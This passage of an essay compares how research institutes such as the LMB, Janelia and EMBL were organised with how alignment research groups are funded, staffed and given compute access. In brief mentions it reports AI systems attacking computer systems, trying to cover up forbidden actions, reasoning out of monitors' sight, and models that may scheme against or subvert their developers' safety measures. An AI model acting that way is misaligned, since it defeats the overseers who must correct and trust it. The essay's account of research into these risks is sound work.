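Janelia also chose its research subjects after construction had started in 2003, whereas Perutz had been working on haemoglobin for 25 years by the time he got his building. After a series of workshops in 2004, Janelia settled on studying how circuits of neurons process information and developing new ways of making and analysing biological images.

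### What the founders learned in twelve years

In *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), Rubin and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, counted 190 people in 41 laboratories, or fewer than five per laboratory. Half were postdocs and most of the rest were staff scientists. Rubin and O'Shea concluded that small groups can achieve a great deal if they work together on a few shared problems and have good support.

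Small groups could often invent a tool but not turn it into something hundreds of other laboratories could use, so in 2008 Janelia Research Campus began setting up project teams, which work rather like biotechnology start-ups. A project scientist leads each team, and its specialists do work that wouldn't make a good doctoral thesis. Janelia later reported five large projects with about 60 staff in total. One team improves GCaMP, a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Another maps the wiring of the fruit fly's nervous system, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents a complete map for one male fly, from the brain to the nerve cord.

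People at the LMB ran into the same limit. Sulston left to become the first director of what is now the Wellcome Sanger Institute, which sequenced DNA at a scale that no small group could manage. Janelia kept its large-scale work in-house. Both examples suggest that small groups are better at inventing a method than at using it at scale, and that somebody has to plan for the larger effort.

Rubin and O'Shea also found that they could recruit excellent scientists without offering tenure, since many of their recruits had given up tenured posts. This is reasonable evidence about recruitment, but it does not show whether people without tenure take on projects as long as Perutz's. Rubin and O'Shea learned to hire only people who already wanted to work in Janelia's way, because they could rarely change anyone's working style afterwards.

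The campus also slowly became more conventional unless managers pushed back. People put more effort into continuing successful programmes and documenting their own achievements, and less into risky work with other groups. Pelham, by contrast, thought the LMB's culture was much easier to maintain than to create.

Tenure may explain the difference. The LMB's senior scientists stayed long enough to pass their habits on to newcomers. Nearly everyone at Janelia will eventually need a job elsewhere, and other employers look at who is listed first and last on a paper. Rubin and O'Shea recognised this problem and tried to offset it by rewarding collaboration in performance reviews and giving departing group leaders generous funding to take with them.

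Janelia Research Campus's remedy for the drift was more turnover. Its *About Us* page dates the new model to 2017. Each research area would last about 15 years, and Janelia would eventually run three at a time, replacing one every five years. Other funders would take up an area that succeeded, and Janelia should probably give up on one that was still stuck after 15 years.

The rules for appointments were stricter. New group leaders would get a five-year appointment and, after a successful review, five more years. They could then compete to become HHMI investigators at another institution. Those who failed the ten-year review would get about $1.5 million over two years to help them move.

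Perutz would have fared badly under these rules. If he had started at Janelia in 1937, he would have had to leave in 1947, and a 15-year programme on protein structure would have closed in 1952, a year before he found a way to get the phases. He might have carried on elsewhere with HHMI's money, but only if the reviewers had judged his work worth funding after ten years without a structure.

### The transparent fish

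In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would reorganise much of its work around *Danionella*, a tiny fish with see-through skin and no top to its skull, which lets researchers watch the whole brain of a living adult through a microscope. Michigan Public's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reported that the number of Janelia scientists working on the fish would probably rise from about 10 to 100 or more. The adult fish's brain has about 650,000 neurons, roughly eight times as many as the brains of the zebrafish larvae in which Janelia's scientists already record activity. O'Shea would be delighted to understand a single complex behaviour, such as swimming in schools, within ten years. A second project will build an AI system to help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data.

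To make room, Janelia is closing both of its current research areas. One began in 2019 and the other in 2022, so both will end well short of 15 years (McMurray 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*). Six to eight rodent laboratories must wind down over about three years, and each will get an extra $1 million for the transition. Janelia offered some other groups the chance to adapt their research to the new projects.

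Two of the scientists who have to leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. One group leader said that four or five years was enough to set up new experiments but not to turn them into papers that other employers would value. The scientists have an interest in the matter, but the dates support their complaint. Janelia also bars its group leaders from outside funding, so they have no grants of their own to rely on. Internal funding freed them from grant committees but left them dependent on a single decision by HHMI. The LMB's group leaders depend on the MRC in much the same way, though they can get tenure.

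Rubin told McMurray that the investigators in both areas were "first-rate", but that other institutions would have done their research if Janelia had not. In 2006 HHMI had proposed a similar standard for judging the campus after 20 years, the "deletion test" of whether science would look substantially different without Janelia's contributions. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia passed. Rubin's 2026 assessment of its two newest programmes was much less favourable. It is more convincing than praise would have been, although it also served to justify the closures.

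Janelia's test is a strange one for a copy of the LMB, because some of the LMB's most famous work would fail it. Other teams were close behind on both DNA and the ribosome, so a manager who applied the test strictly might have ended both projects. The haemoglobin work would pass easily. The test makes sense for HHMI, which already pays hundreds of scientists at universities and wants Janelia to do something different, but a founder whose aim is important discoveries should consider what the test would rule out before adopting it.

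Outside neuroscientists disagreed about the fish. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University thought, based on Janelia's description, that it was the right animal for the problem. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington called it a "niche topic of uncertain value" at a time when money for science was short. Brenner's worm must have looked similarly odd in 1963, and he also chose an animal whose cells he could follow. But he chose it for his own group, and other people joined as results came in. Janelia's leaders chose the fish for a large part of the campus, so many more careers will suffer if they are wrong.

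### The European Molecular Biology Laboratory

Kendrew became the first head of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in the mid-1970s. Its main site is in Heidelberg, Germany, and its member governments fund it jointly. Kendrew knew the LMB as well as anyone, but EMBL differs from the LMB in important ways.

When Janelia's planners studied EMBL, its group leaders started with a five-year term and almost always got a final term of four years. About 15%, all of whom took on administrative duties, then received open-ended appointments, which the director could end with four years' notice. The idea was that group leaders have less reason to compete and more reason to help each other if they all have to leave after the same time, however good they are.

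EMBL was less strict about group size. It paid for four or five technicians or postdocs per group, and most leaders added one doctoral student a year. If students stay about four years, that makes roughly ten people including the leader, which matches the average for established groups. Leaders could also apply for outside grants and take on as many people as their space could hold. EMBL's scientists disagreed about whether allowing outside money was wise.

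| | LMB | Janelia | EMBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual group size | Four to eight people under each leader | Two scientists under a new leader, then four | About ten in established groups |
| Money | More than 80% from the MRC in 2013 | All from HHMI | Core funding plus outside grants |
| How long group leaders stay | Indefinitely, if they get tenure after six years | Up to ten years if new, or 14 if senior under the 2019 rules | Nine years for most |
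| Setting | University city | Rural campus | Main site in a university city |

Bradke and colleagues credited EMBL with three Nobel Prizes, apparently counting each laureate separately. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus shared the 1995 prize in medicine for finding genes that control how a fruit fly embryo develops. They did the main work at EMBL over about three years around 1980. Jacques Dubochet worked out how to freeze molecules in water without ice crystals forming while he was at EMBL in the early 1980s, and he shared the 2017 chemistry prize with Henderson.

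These are good results for an institute in its first decade, and they came from people who did not stay long. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus left in 1981, and Dubochet left in 1987, after nine years. Dubochet invented the freezing technique in that time, while Henderson, who shared a prize with him for the same method, spent some forty years on the wider problem of getting atomic structures from electron microscopes. A field may need both kinds of scientist, but an institute with fixed terms will mostly produce work that can be finished within them.

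### Arc and other newer institutes

Wealthy donors have paid for several new institutes since 2020. The essay *Things I learned talking to the new breed of scientific institution* describes five of them, based on interviews with people involved in or familiar with these institutes. The Arc Institute in California, which opened in 2021, is the most like the LMB. It studies the life sciences and gives its lead scientists internal money to work on whatever they like. It is affiliated with Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Janelia also has university partners, for training doctoral students, but none is close to its campus.

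The essay compares Arc to old industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs and does not mention the LMB, so Arc may resemble the LMB without having copied it. Arc is also only five years old, which may be too young to judge its results. Even HHMI's investigators took four or five years to outperform comparable scientists, and Arc had to hire people and equip laboratories first.

The interviews support what Rubin and O'Shea learned about recruitment. Some of the new institutes regretted hiring talented people who disagreed with the institute's approach. These scientists used up money and staff on other aims, and their colleagues began to doubt the institute's principles. Interviewees also described organisations that hired a hundred scientists within a few months and then split into factions. The LMB's unit, by comparison, took about a decade to grow from four people to forty.

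### Whether any copy has matched the original

The planners of Janelia Research Campus credited the LMB with eight Nobel Prizes for work done between 1950 and 1980, when it never had more than 250 scientists and support staff. A Janelia leaflet gives the campus's staff as about 600 and its annual budget as $130 million, roughly two and a half times the LMB's core budget in 2018. The leaflet lists one Nobel laureate, Eric Betzig, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize for light microscopes that show much finer detail than physicists once thought possible.

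Betzig and Harald Hess, who had both worked at Bell Labs, built their first microscope of this kind in Hess's living room in California. They published the results in the summer of 2006, before Janelia Research Campus opened, though HHMI had recruited Betzig by then. The campus's unusual rules therefore can't have caused the discovery, although its *Janelia's Philosophy* presents "Nobel Prize-winning science" as a result of them. The prize is better evidence that Janelia could attract excellent people.

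Prizes often arrive late, so it is fairer to compare Janelia's 20 years with the LMB's first 20 years in its 1962 building than with the LMB's whole history. In those years, LMB scientists won two prizes for work done mostly in that building, Sanger's in 1980 and Klug's in 1982. If Janelia could also expect two in its first 20 years, and prizes arrive independently, the chance of none would be $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If it should expect four because its staff is larger, the chance would be about 2%.

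The second figure looks bad for Janelia, but both calculations are rough. Janelia's headcount includes staff who run a conference centre and housing, so it is a poor measure of how much research Janelia does. The wait for a prize can also be much longer than it was for Sanger's DNA sequencing. Henderson waited 27 years after his atomic model of bacteriorhodopsin, and Levitt waited about forty. Janelia has not matched the LMB at the same age, but it may still win prizes for work its scientists have already done.

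Janelia does better on other measures. By 2019 the three main GCaMP papers had received more than 3,600 citations, and Janelia had sent its fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories. Scientists elsewhere chose to use these tools, so the figures are more independent than the founders' opinion of their own campus. But Rubin and O'Shea selected the examples and did not compare them with what other institutes achieved for the same money. About half of the LMB's prizes were for methods, so making widely used tools is at least the right kind of work for an institute that copied it.

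Nobody outside HHMI seems to have published a full evaluation of Janelia. A good one is possible because HHMI's leaders knew the alternative in 2001, which was to increase the number of HHMI investigators from 300 to 360. An evaluator could compare Janelia's results with those of a similar-sized sample of investigators, at the same cost.

HHMI could also find out how often Janelia's risky projects succeeded, which nobody knows for the LMB. In 2004 Rubin told Physics Today that he wanted applicants whose ideas had a 20% chance of success and would turn away anyone whose idea had a 90% chance. If each of 24 groups pursued one such 20% idea, about five should succeed. Rubin and O'Shea did not report how many did, but HHMI presumably still has the applications and could check what happened to each idea.

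EMBL has probably come closest to matching the LMB. Work done there in its first decade led to two Nobel Prizes. But EMBL is now larger than the LMB, and it has fewer prizes both in total and relative to its size.

### Why the copies have fallen short

A copy of the LMB would probably do worse than the original even if its founder got everything right. Founders choose to copy an institute because its record is extraordinary, and extraordinary records usually owe something to luck. An institute run the same way with ordinary luck should win fewer prizes.

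Differences in the scientists each institute hired may explain part of the gap, though the evidence is mixed. According to Janelia's leaflet, eight of its group leaders are members of the US National Academy of Sciences, so it has hired distinguished scientists. But it competes with HHMI's own investigator programme, which lets scientists stay at their universities. Some of the best candidates must have preferred that to a rural campus without tenure. The LMB had no such rival within the MRC.

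Timing seems more important. HHMI chose its first research areas because they were under-supported for their potential, but neuroscience was already a large field. Perutz's generation had a few central questions whose answers would explain a lot, such as how a gene copies itself. A map of a fly's brain is impressive, but scientists still have to work out what the circuits do. The two EMBL prizes also fit this explanation. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus searched systematically for the genes that shape an embryo when few others were doing so, and they needed only a few years.

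A neighbouring university is the hardest to assess of the LMB features that Janelia left out. The LMB's founders relied heavily on Cambridge's computer and on chemists in nearby departments. Janelia has the money to buy computers and hire chemists, but it can't easily buy chance contact with people who work on something entirely different. If Arc does much better than Janelia over the next 20 years, its closer ties to universities could be one reason.

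Job security is a stronger candidate. EMBL's laureates made major discoveries on fixed terms, so tenure isn't always necessary. But in the histories of the LMB's discoveries, the most common factor was funding that continued through years without results. Janelia copied this only for the campus as a whole, which HHMI has supported for 20 years. HHMI has never promised a new group leader more than about ten years, and since 2026 Janelia's scientists have had good reason to doubt even promises of that length. Janelia's record is therefore a fair test of small groups with internal funding and excellent shared facilities, but not of letting someone like Perutz or Henderson work on one problem for 20 years or more.

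## How alignment research organisations are set up

Alignment researchers mostly work in AI companies, independent organisations, government institutes, or universities that receive grants for this work. Each has some but not all of the LMB's features.

### Teams and their sizes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ alignment researchers to work on the companies' own models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, almost all with a named leader. One studies interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Another studies control, or how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its developers' safety measures. Google DeepMind had seven such teams. This structure looks a little like the LMB's many small groups, but current headcounts for each team are hard to find.

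Safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared, which also included xAI and Meta. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) is a report from the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Those 200 are about half as many as the people who do research at the LMB, but they include staff who build guardrails and carry out investigations.

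OpenAI also reorganises its teams often. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had ended a seven-person team it created in 2024. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that separate leaders inside existing teams now handle biological risks and cybersecurity. The LMB, by comparison, opened with three divisions and more than fifty years later had four.

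Among independent organisations, Resolution has published the clearest plans. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, less than the $160 million it then received from Coefficient Giving. Other outside groups include:

- Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who are supposed to control them;
- METR, which measures what frontier models can do;
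- Transluce, which builds tools for studying how AI systems behave.

Current figures for the staff and income of these three are harder to find. Apollo Research assigned six people to a single project in November 2026, so it is presumably bigger than a typical LMB group.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the main example of a government institute. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the institute's technical staff at more than 100, though only some work on alignment. Some of the institute's senior alignment researchers, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have left for Resolution.

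### Who chooses the questions

At the LMB, group leaders choose their own research questions. Company researchers may have more of this freedom than outsiders expect. Arb Research quotes Altman saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". However, an OpenAI job advertisement for an alignment researcher also lists helping to build successful methods into the company's models and working with product-facing teams. A researcher in that job can choose between ideas, but has a strong reason to prefer ones the company can soon use.

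Publication rules can further narrow researchers' choice of projects. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who check papers for unflattering implications. People avoid projects they don't expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but thought this would probably be harder now.

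Resolution chose to stay independent partly for this reason. Its founders think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They also want to be free to say loudly that alignment is difficult if they find that it is. Research directors will choose the direction of their own areas and report to Irving. If five directors shared 60 people, each would lead about twelve, more than most LMB group leaders supervise, though the directors could divide their areas into smaller teams.

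The Alignment Project lets applicants propose their own questions but selects among them. More than 800 people or teams applied to the first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped them refine their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. About one application in thirteen succeeded. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. The LMB's founders would have liked this range of disciplines but not the application process, because applicants have to explain in advance how their work will lead to a useful result, which Sulston was glad he did not have to do.

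### How long the money lasts

The Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000 for a whole project. The LMB's core budget in 2018 averaged almost £700,000 a year for each group, although this also paid for workshops and other shared services. The Alignment Project's grants are therefore closer to ordinary project grants, which LMB group leaders don't have to apply for, than to the LMB's core funding.

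Applicants also can't count on another round. When UK AISI announced the winners, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The programme's funders include governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total.

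Independent organisations depend heavily on a small number of donors. Transformer reported in 2025 that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Resolution's single grant equals more than three-quarters of that amount. A donor this large can act as quickly as Himsworth did at the MRC, but an organisation that loses that donor's support may struggle to replace it.

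Resolution's grant is also very large for the number of people it will support. Spread over five years and 60 staff, $160 million would come to about $530,000 per person per year. The LMB's 2018 core budget was about £90,000 (roughly $120,000) per researcher. Salaries and computing probably account for much of the difference. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, and it expects to need at least ten times its original fundraising target if this works.

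New groups have often started with far less. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay that a founder of Apollo Research wrote soon after starting it, proposed a starter package for groups of up to five people. Each person would get $100,000 to $300,000 for about a year, to cover salary, computing and all other expenses. If the project failed, the group could disband. This is a sensible way to test whether people work well together, but it gives them little reason to begin anything that needs five years. HHMI's investigators took four or five years to outperform comparable scientists, so a funder who judged these groups after one year could easily drop the best of them.

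### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised something close to core funding to a new team, Superalignment, set up to find ways of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, to be used over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. They hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to solve the main technical problems within the same four years.

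In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team had a share of the company's normal computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and its requests for more were routinely refused. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

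The New Yorker later spoke to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. According to passages reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, they said the team actually received 1–2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

The 20% and the 1–2% are not directly comparable, because the promise referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company kept buying more. If, for illustration, its total doubled while the team existed, the full promise would have equalled 10% of the new total, and the team would have received between a tenth and a fifth of what was promised. But if OpenAI meant to deliver the promise in four equal yearly parts, the first part would have equalled only 2.5% of the new total, and the team would have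 received between 40% and 80% of that part. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which reading was right. The MRC's first commitment to Perutz was more specific, at £2,550 a year for five years.

Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. One source said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. After the vote, Sutskever stopped directing the team, which lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. The LMB also owed a great deal to one well-placed supporter, Himsworth, but by the time he left the MRC in 1968, it had its own building, permanent posts and several Nobel Prizes. Superalignment had none of these when it lost Sutskever, less than a year after it was founded.

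The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Nobody can tell what it would have achieved with the full amount, so the case is weak evidence on whether core funding helps alignment research. It is much better evidence that a company's public promise is a poor substitute for core funding. Under quarterly budgets, Perutz would have had to defend his haemoglobin project more than sixty times before he worked out how to determine the phases.

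Bell Labs protected research for decades, but its owner, AT&T, was a telephone monopoly and did not have to choose between its researchers and a product that might keep it ahead of a rival. OpenAI has to make that choice regularly, and its decision can change in either direction. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In August 2026, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. This helps the people doing that work now, but a researcher planning a five-year project can't rely on the compute remaining available.

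### Computing power and frontier models

For alignment researchers who run experiments, the nearest equivalent of the LMB's workshops is computing power, engineers and access to frontier models. A mathematician can do without most of this, but someone studying how training changes a frontier model's behaviour needs all three.

AI companies have a clear advantage in access to frontier models and computing. Transformer estimated that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on such models and large amounts of computing. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics, whereas any researcher at the LMB could use its workshops.

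UK AISI advertises priority access to the leading models, and the Alignment Project can give grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models. These credits are enough for many experiments, but they usually only let researchers query a finished model, not observe or change its training.

Outside evaluators have negotiated somewhat better access, with conditions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company let it use a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards, and read the unedited reasoning the model writes before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR disclosed these terms at the top of that account.

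In September 2026 Altman promised that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced the first agreements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them during training, in tests or when OpenAI's own staff use them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

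These pilots fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access much more restricted than an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved credit for starting voluntarily. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly describe the limits it worked under, which should help readers judge its results.

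The LMB's founders depended on other people's machines too. Kendrew calculated the structure of myoglobin on computers that belonged to the university's Mathematical Laboratory, which had no commercial interest in what he found. An AI company that lends its model to an outside researcher, however, has a direct interest in the result. A visit of six weeks or four months is long enough to test a model, but probably too short to invent a new way of studying one, and about half of the LMB's prizes were for new methods.

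### Shared offices in London and Berkeley

Some small organisations share an office so that their researchers can meet people from other groups, much as the LMB's canteen brings together people from 55 groups. The London Initiative for Safe AI and Constellation, in Berkeley, have each given desks to researchers from several organisations. Unlike at the LMB, the people sharing an office may have different employers and compete for the same donors.

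Resolution would rather put the different approaches in one organisation. Its founders argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that exchange ideas only every six months will get very few rounds of discussion. They plan a large office in Berkeley, although some researchers will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and so will miss the lunches there.

Alignment researchers probably lack other things more than chances to meet each other. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where friends, colleagues and partners often work in the same few buildings. In Catalini's study of the Jussieu campus, proximity mainly helped laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Alignment researchers in Berkeley who already socialise together don't have that trouble.

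Alignment researchers may have more to gain from meeting outsiders. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. One reason they gave was that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. The LMB's canteen brought together physicists, chemists and geneticists who knew different things. A shared office is much less useful when everyone in it has read the same blog posts, and it may make groupthink worse.

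Shared offices would be fairly easy to study. Someone with records of who sat where and when each organisation moved in or out could count the joint papers that followed, as Catalini did in Paris. This would work best where people had little choice about where they sat.

### Duties that compete with research

Most alignment researchers outside universities have no undergraduates to teach, but they have other duties. At companies, these include product work and getting papers through review. Security also takes time, and Resolution's founders hope that a large organisation can spread its cost over many projects.

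Independent organisations have to raise money. Resolution did so within weeks, but few new groups have founders with such strong reputations. A group on a one-year starter grant would have to begin looking for its next grant within months. Some organisations also develop products. Apollo Research promotes a monitoring tool, Watcher, and Transluce has Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. Such tools can be useful to research and may bring in money, but somebody has to maintain them and help the users. The founder of Apollo Research warned that groups that take venture capital will eventually have to make a product, though he thought this could be worth it because there are many more venture capitalists than donors.

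Mentoring is the closest counterpart to teaching. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argued that many capable mentors worked at large companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. It guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many suitable people as places. The essay is several years old and its author was hiring at the time, but the rise in applications suggests that the shortage persists.

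Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. This will save its senior researchers time, but its founders admit that it may reduce opportunities for beginners. The LMB excused its scientists from teaching undergraduates but took in many doctoral students and postdocs. If it had avoided beginners altogether, it would have had no place for the young Crick.

### The comparison with the LMB

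| Feature | LMB | Teams in AI companies | Independent organisations | UK AISI | Alignment Project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Four to eight people under each leader | Varies: Superalignment had about 25 people, mission alignment seven | Resolution plans 40–80 people under a handful of directors | Over 100 technical staff in total | Over 60 separate projects |
| Who chooses the questions | Group leaders | Researchers, within company priorities | Research directors, at Resolution | The institute, within its public mission | Applicants propose and reviewers select |
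| Source and length of money | MRC, five years at a time | The company, which can change budgets quickly | Mostly donors, from about a year upwards | Government | £50,000 to £1 million for one project |
| Workshops, or computing and models | Workshops open to all its researchers | Own models, engineers and computers, with unequal access | Bought or negotiated access | Priority access to leading models | Cloud computing and credits |
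| Canteen | One for the whole laboratory | Company offices | Shared offices, or Resolution's in Berkeley | Its own offices | None in common, but UK AISI offers expert advice |
| Competing duties | Undergraduate teaching is optional | Product work and publication review | Fundraising, mentoring and products | Supporting grantees and other government work | Usual university duties, for academics |

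Resolution is the most like the LMB overall, because it combines substantial funding with autonomous directors and a shared office. But it is new, so most of its column describes plans. The companies come closest on equipment, but their researchers depend on budgets that can change from quarter to quarter. UK AISI is publicly funded, like the LMB, but also does a lot of work other than alignment research.

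### Proposals to copy a historical laboratory

Few people in the field seem to have proposed the LMB, Bell Labs or Janelia as a model for an alignment institute, and there appears to be no detailed plan based on any of them. Resolution's founders argue for putting researchers in one building without citing any historical laboratory.

Cavendish Labs, a small institute in Cavendish, Vermont, set out to study AI safety and pandemic prevention, with its researchers living and working on different floors of the same building. It was named after the town, not the Cambridge physics department where Perutz began, although its founders joked that they hoped to eventually beat the older Cavendish in Nobel Prizes. They planned monthly trips to Boston to avoid isolation, which is also a problem on Janelia's rural campus.

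People have argued informally about whether shared offices for AI organisations resemble Bell Labs. One objection is that Bell Labs brought together technical people who could learn from each other's work, whereas an office that also houses funders or campaigners may mostly help its occupants agree on a common story. Sharing a building could also make it easier for groups with conflicting interests to corrupt one another. Keeping funders out would avoid part of this problem.

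Proposals for AI in general have used larger institutions as models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a plan for a "Bell Labs X", in which government, companies and philanthropists would support corporate research in the United States. Its research institutes would compete to survive, whereas Perutz valued security. The plan covers many kinds of research and is not aimed at alignment.

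CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, is another model. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage discusses a "CERN for AI" and concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that would fit the interests of companies and governments. CERN exists because no single university could afford its accelerators. A similar institute would make sense if alignment researchers mainly needed one very large shared computer. The LMB is a better model if the field needs many small groups that pursue different ideas and can get instruments built when they need them.

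## Which conditions for success hold in alignment research

The LMB's features worked because of conditions that its leaders mostly didn't have to arrange. Core funding worked because the structure of haemoglobin was still worth knowing when it was solved after 22 years. The MRC could leave scientists alone because other scientists would eventually find out whether their results were right. Joyce and Cartwright would call these conditions "support factors", and a founder who copies a feature without them may gain very little. Alignment research has only some of them.

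### How much time there is

Unlike Perutz, alignment researchers have a deadline, because they need a method for controlling a very capable AI system before one is built. Nobody knows when that will be.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates for superhuman AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

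Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They then extrapolate in several ways and get central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

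These forecasts are not very stable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change. The large shift came three months later and depends heavily on a single estimate of speed-up, which METR would not be surprised to find anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

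Unstable forecasts could be wrong in either direction, but most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason not to dismiss the early dates for AI overtaking human researchers, though 18 months of short-range forecasts can't settle when that will happen.

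Even if Lifland and colleagues' forecast is ten years too early and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2037, a 22-year project like the haemoglobin work would be less than half finished if it started in 2027. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an 18-month project has a 70% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 30% chance. The ten-year project's result would have to be more than 2.3 times as valuable to make it the better choice. In practice it would have to be even more valuable, because the same people could finish several short projects in ten years.

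Some long projects may still be worth starting because the people who start them may not have to finish them. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little help) can soon do most research, they could speed up a theoretical programme that people have already begun.

Researchers at the companies have been moving towards shorter projects. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss more. Another is that AI systems have already attacked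 real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to work out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Lindsey's reasons would mostly hold even if superintelligence were 20 years away, so urgent demand explains the change better than timelines do. The change may also leave an opening for an independent institute that keeps trying to explain neural networks completely, since it would have fewer competitors, much as Perutz had few in 1937. But the lack of competition could also be a warning, because the researchers who moved away from that goal know the problem unusually well, and Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult.

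Alignment research can therefore use long-term core funding, but in a modified form. An institute can promise its researchers five or ten years of support while expecting most projects to produce something others can use within a year or two. Kendrew worked in stages like this. For a funder who expects AI to take over soon, the promise also costs less than it seems to. If there is an even chance that the work ends after two years, a ten-year commitment has an expected length of six years.

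### Telling good work from bad

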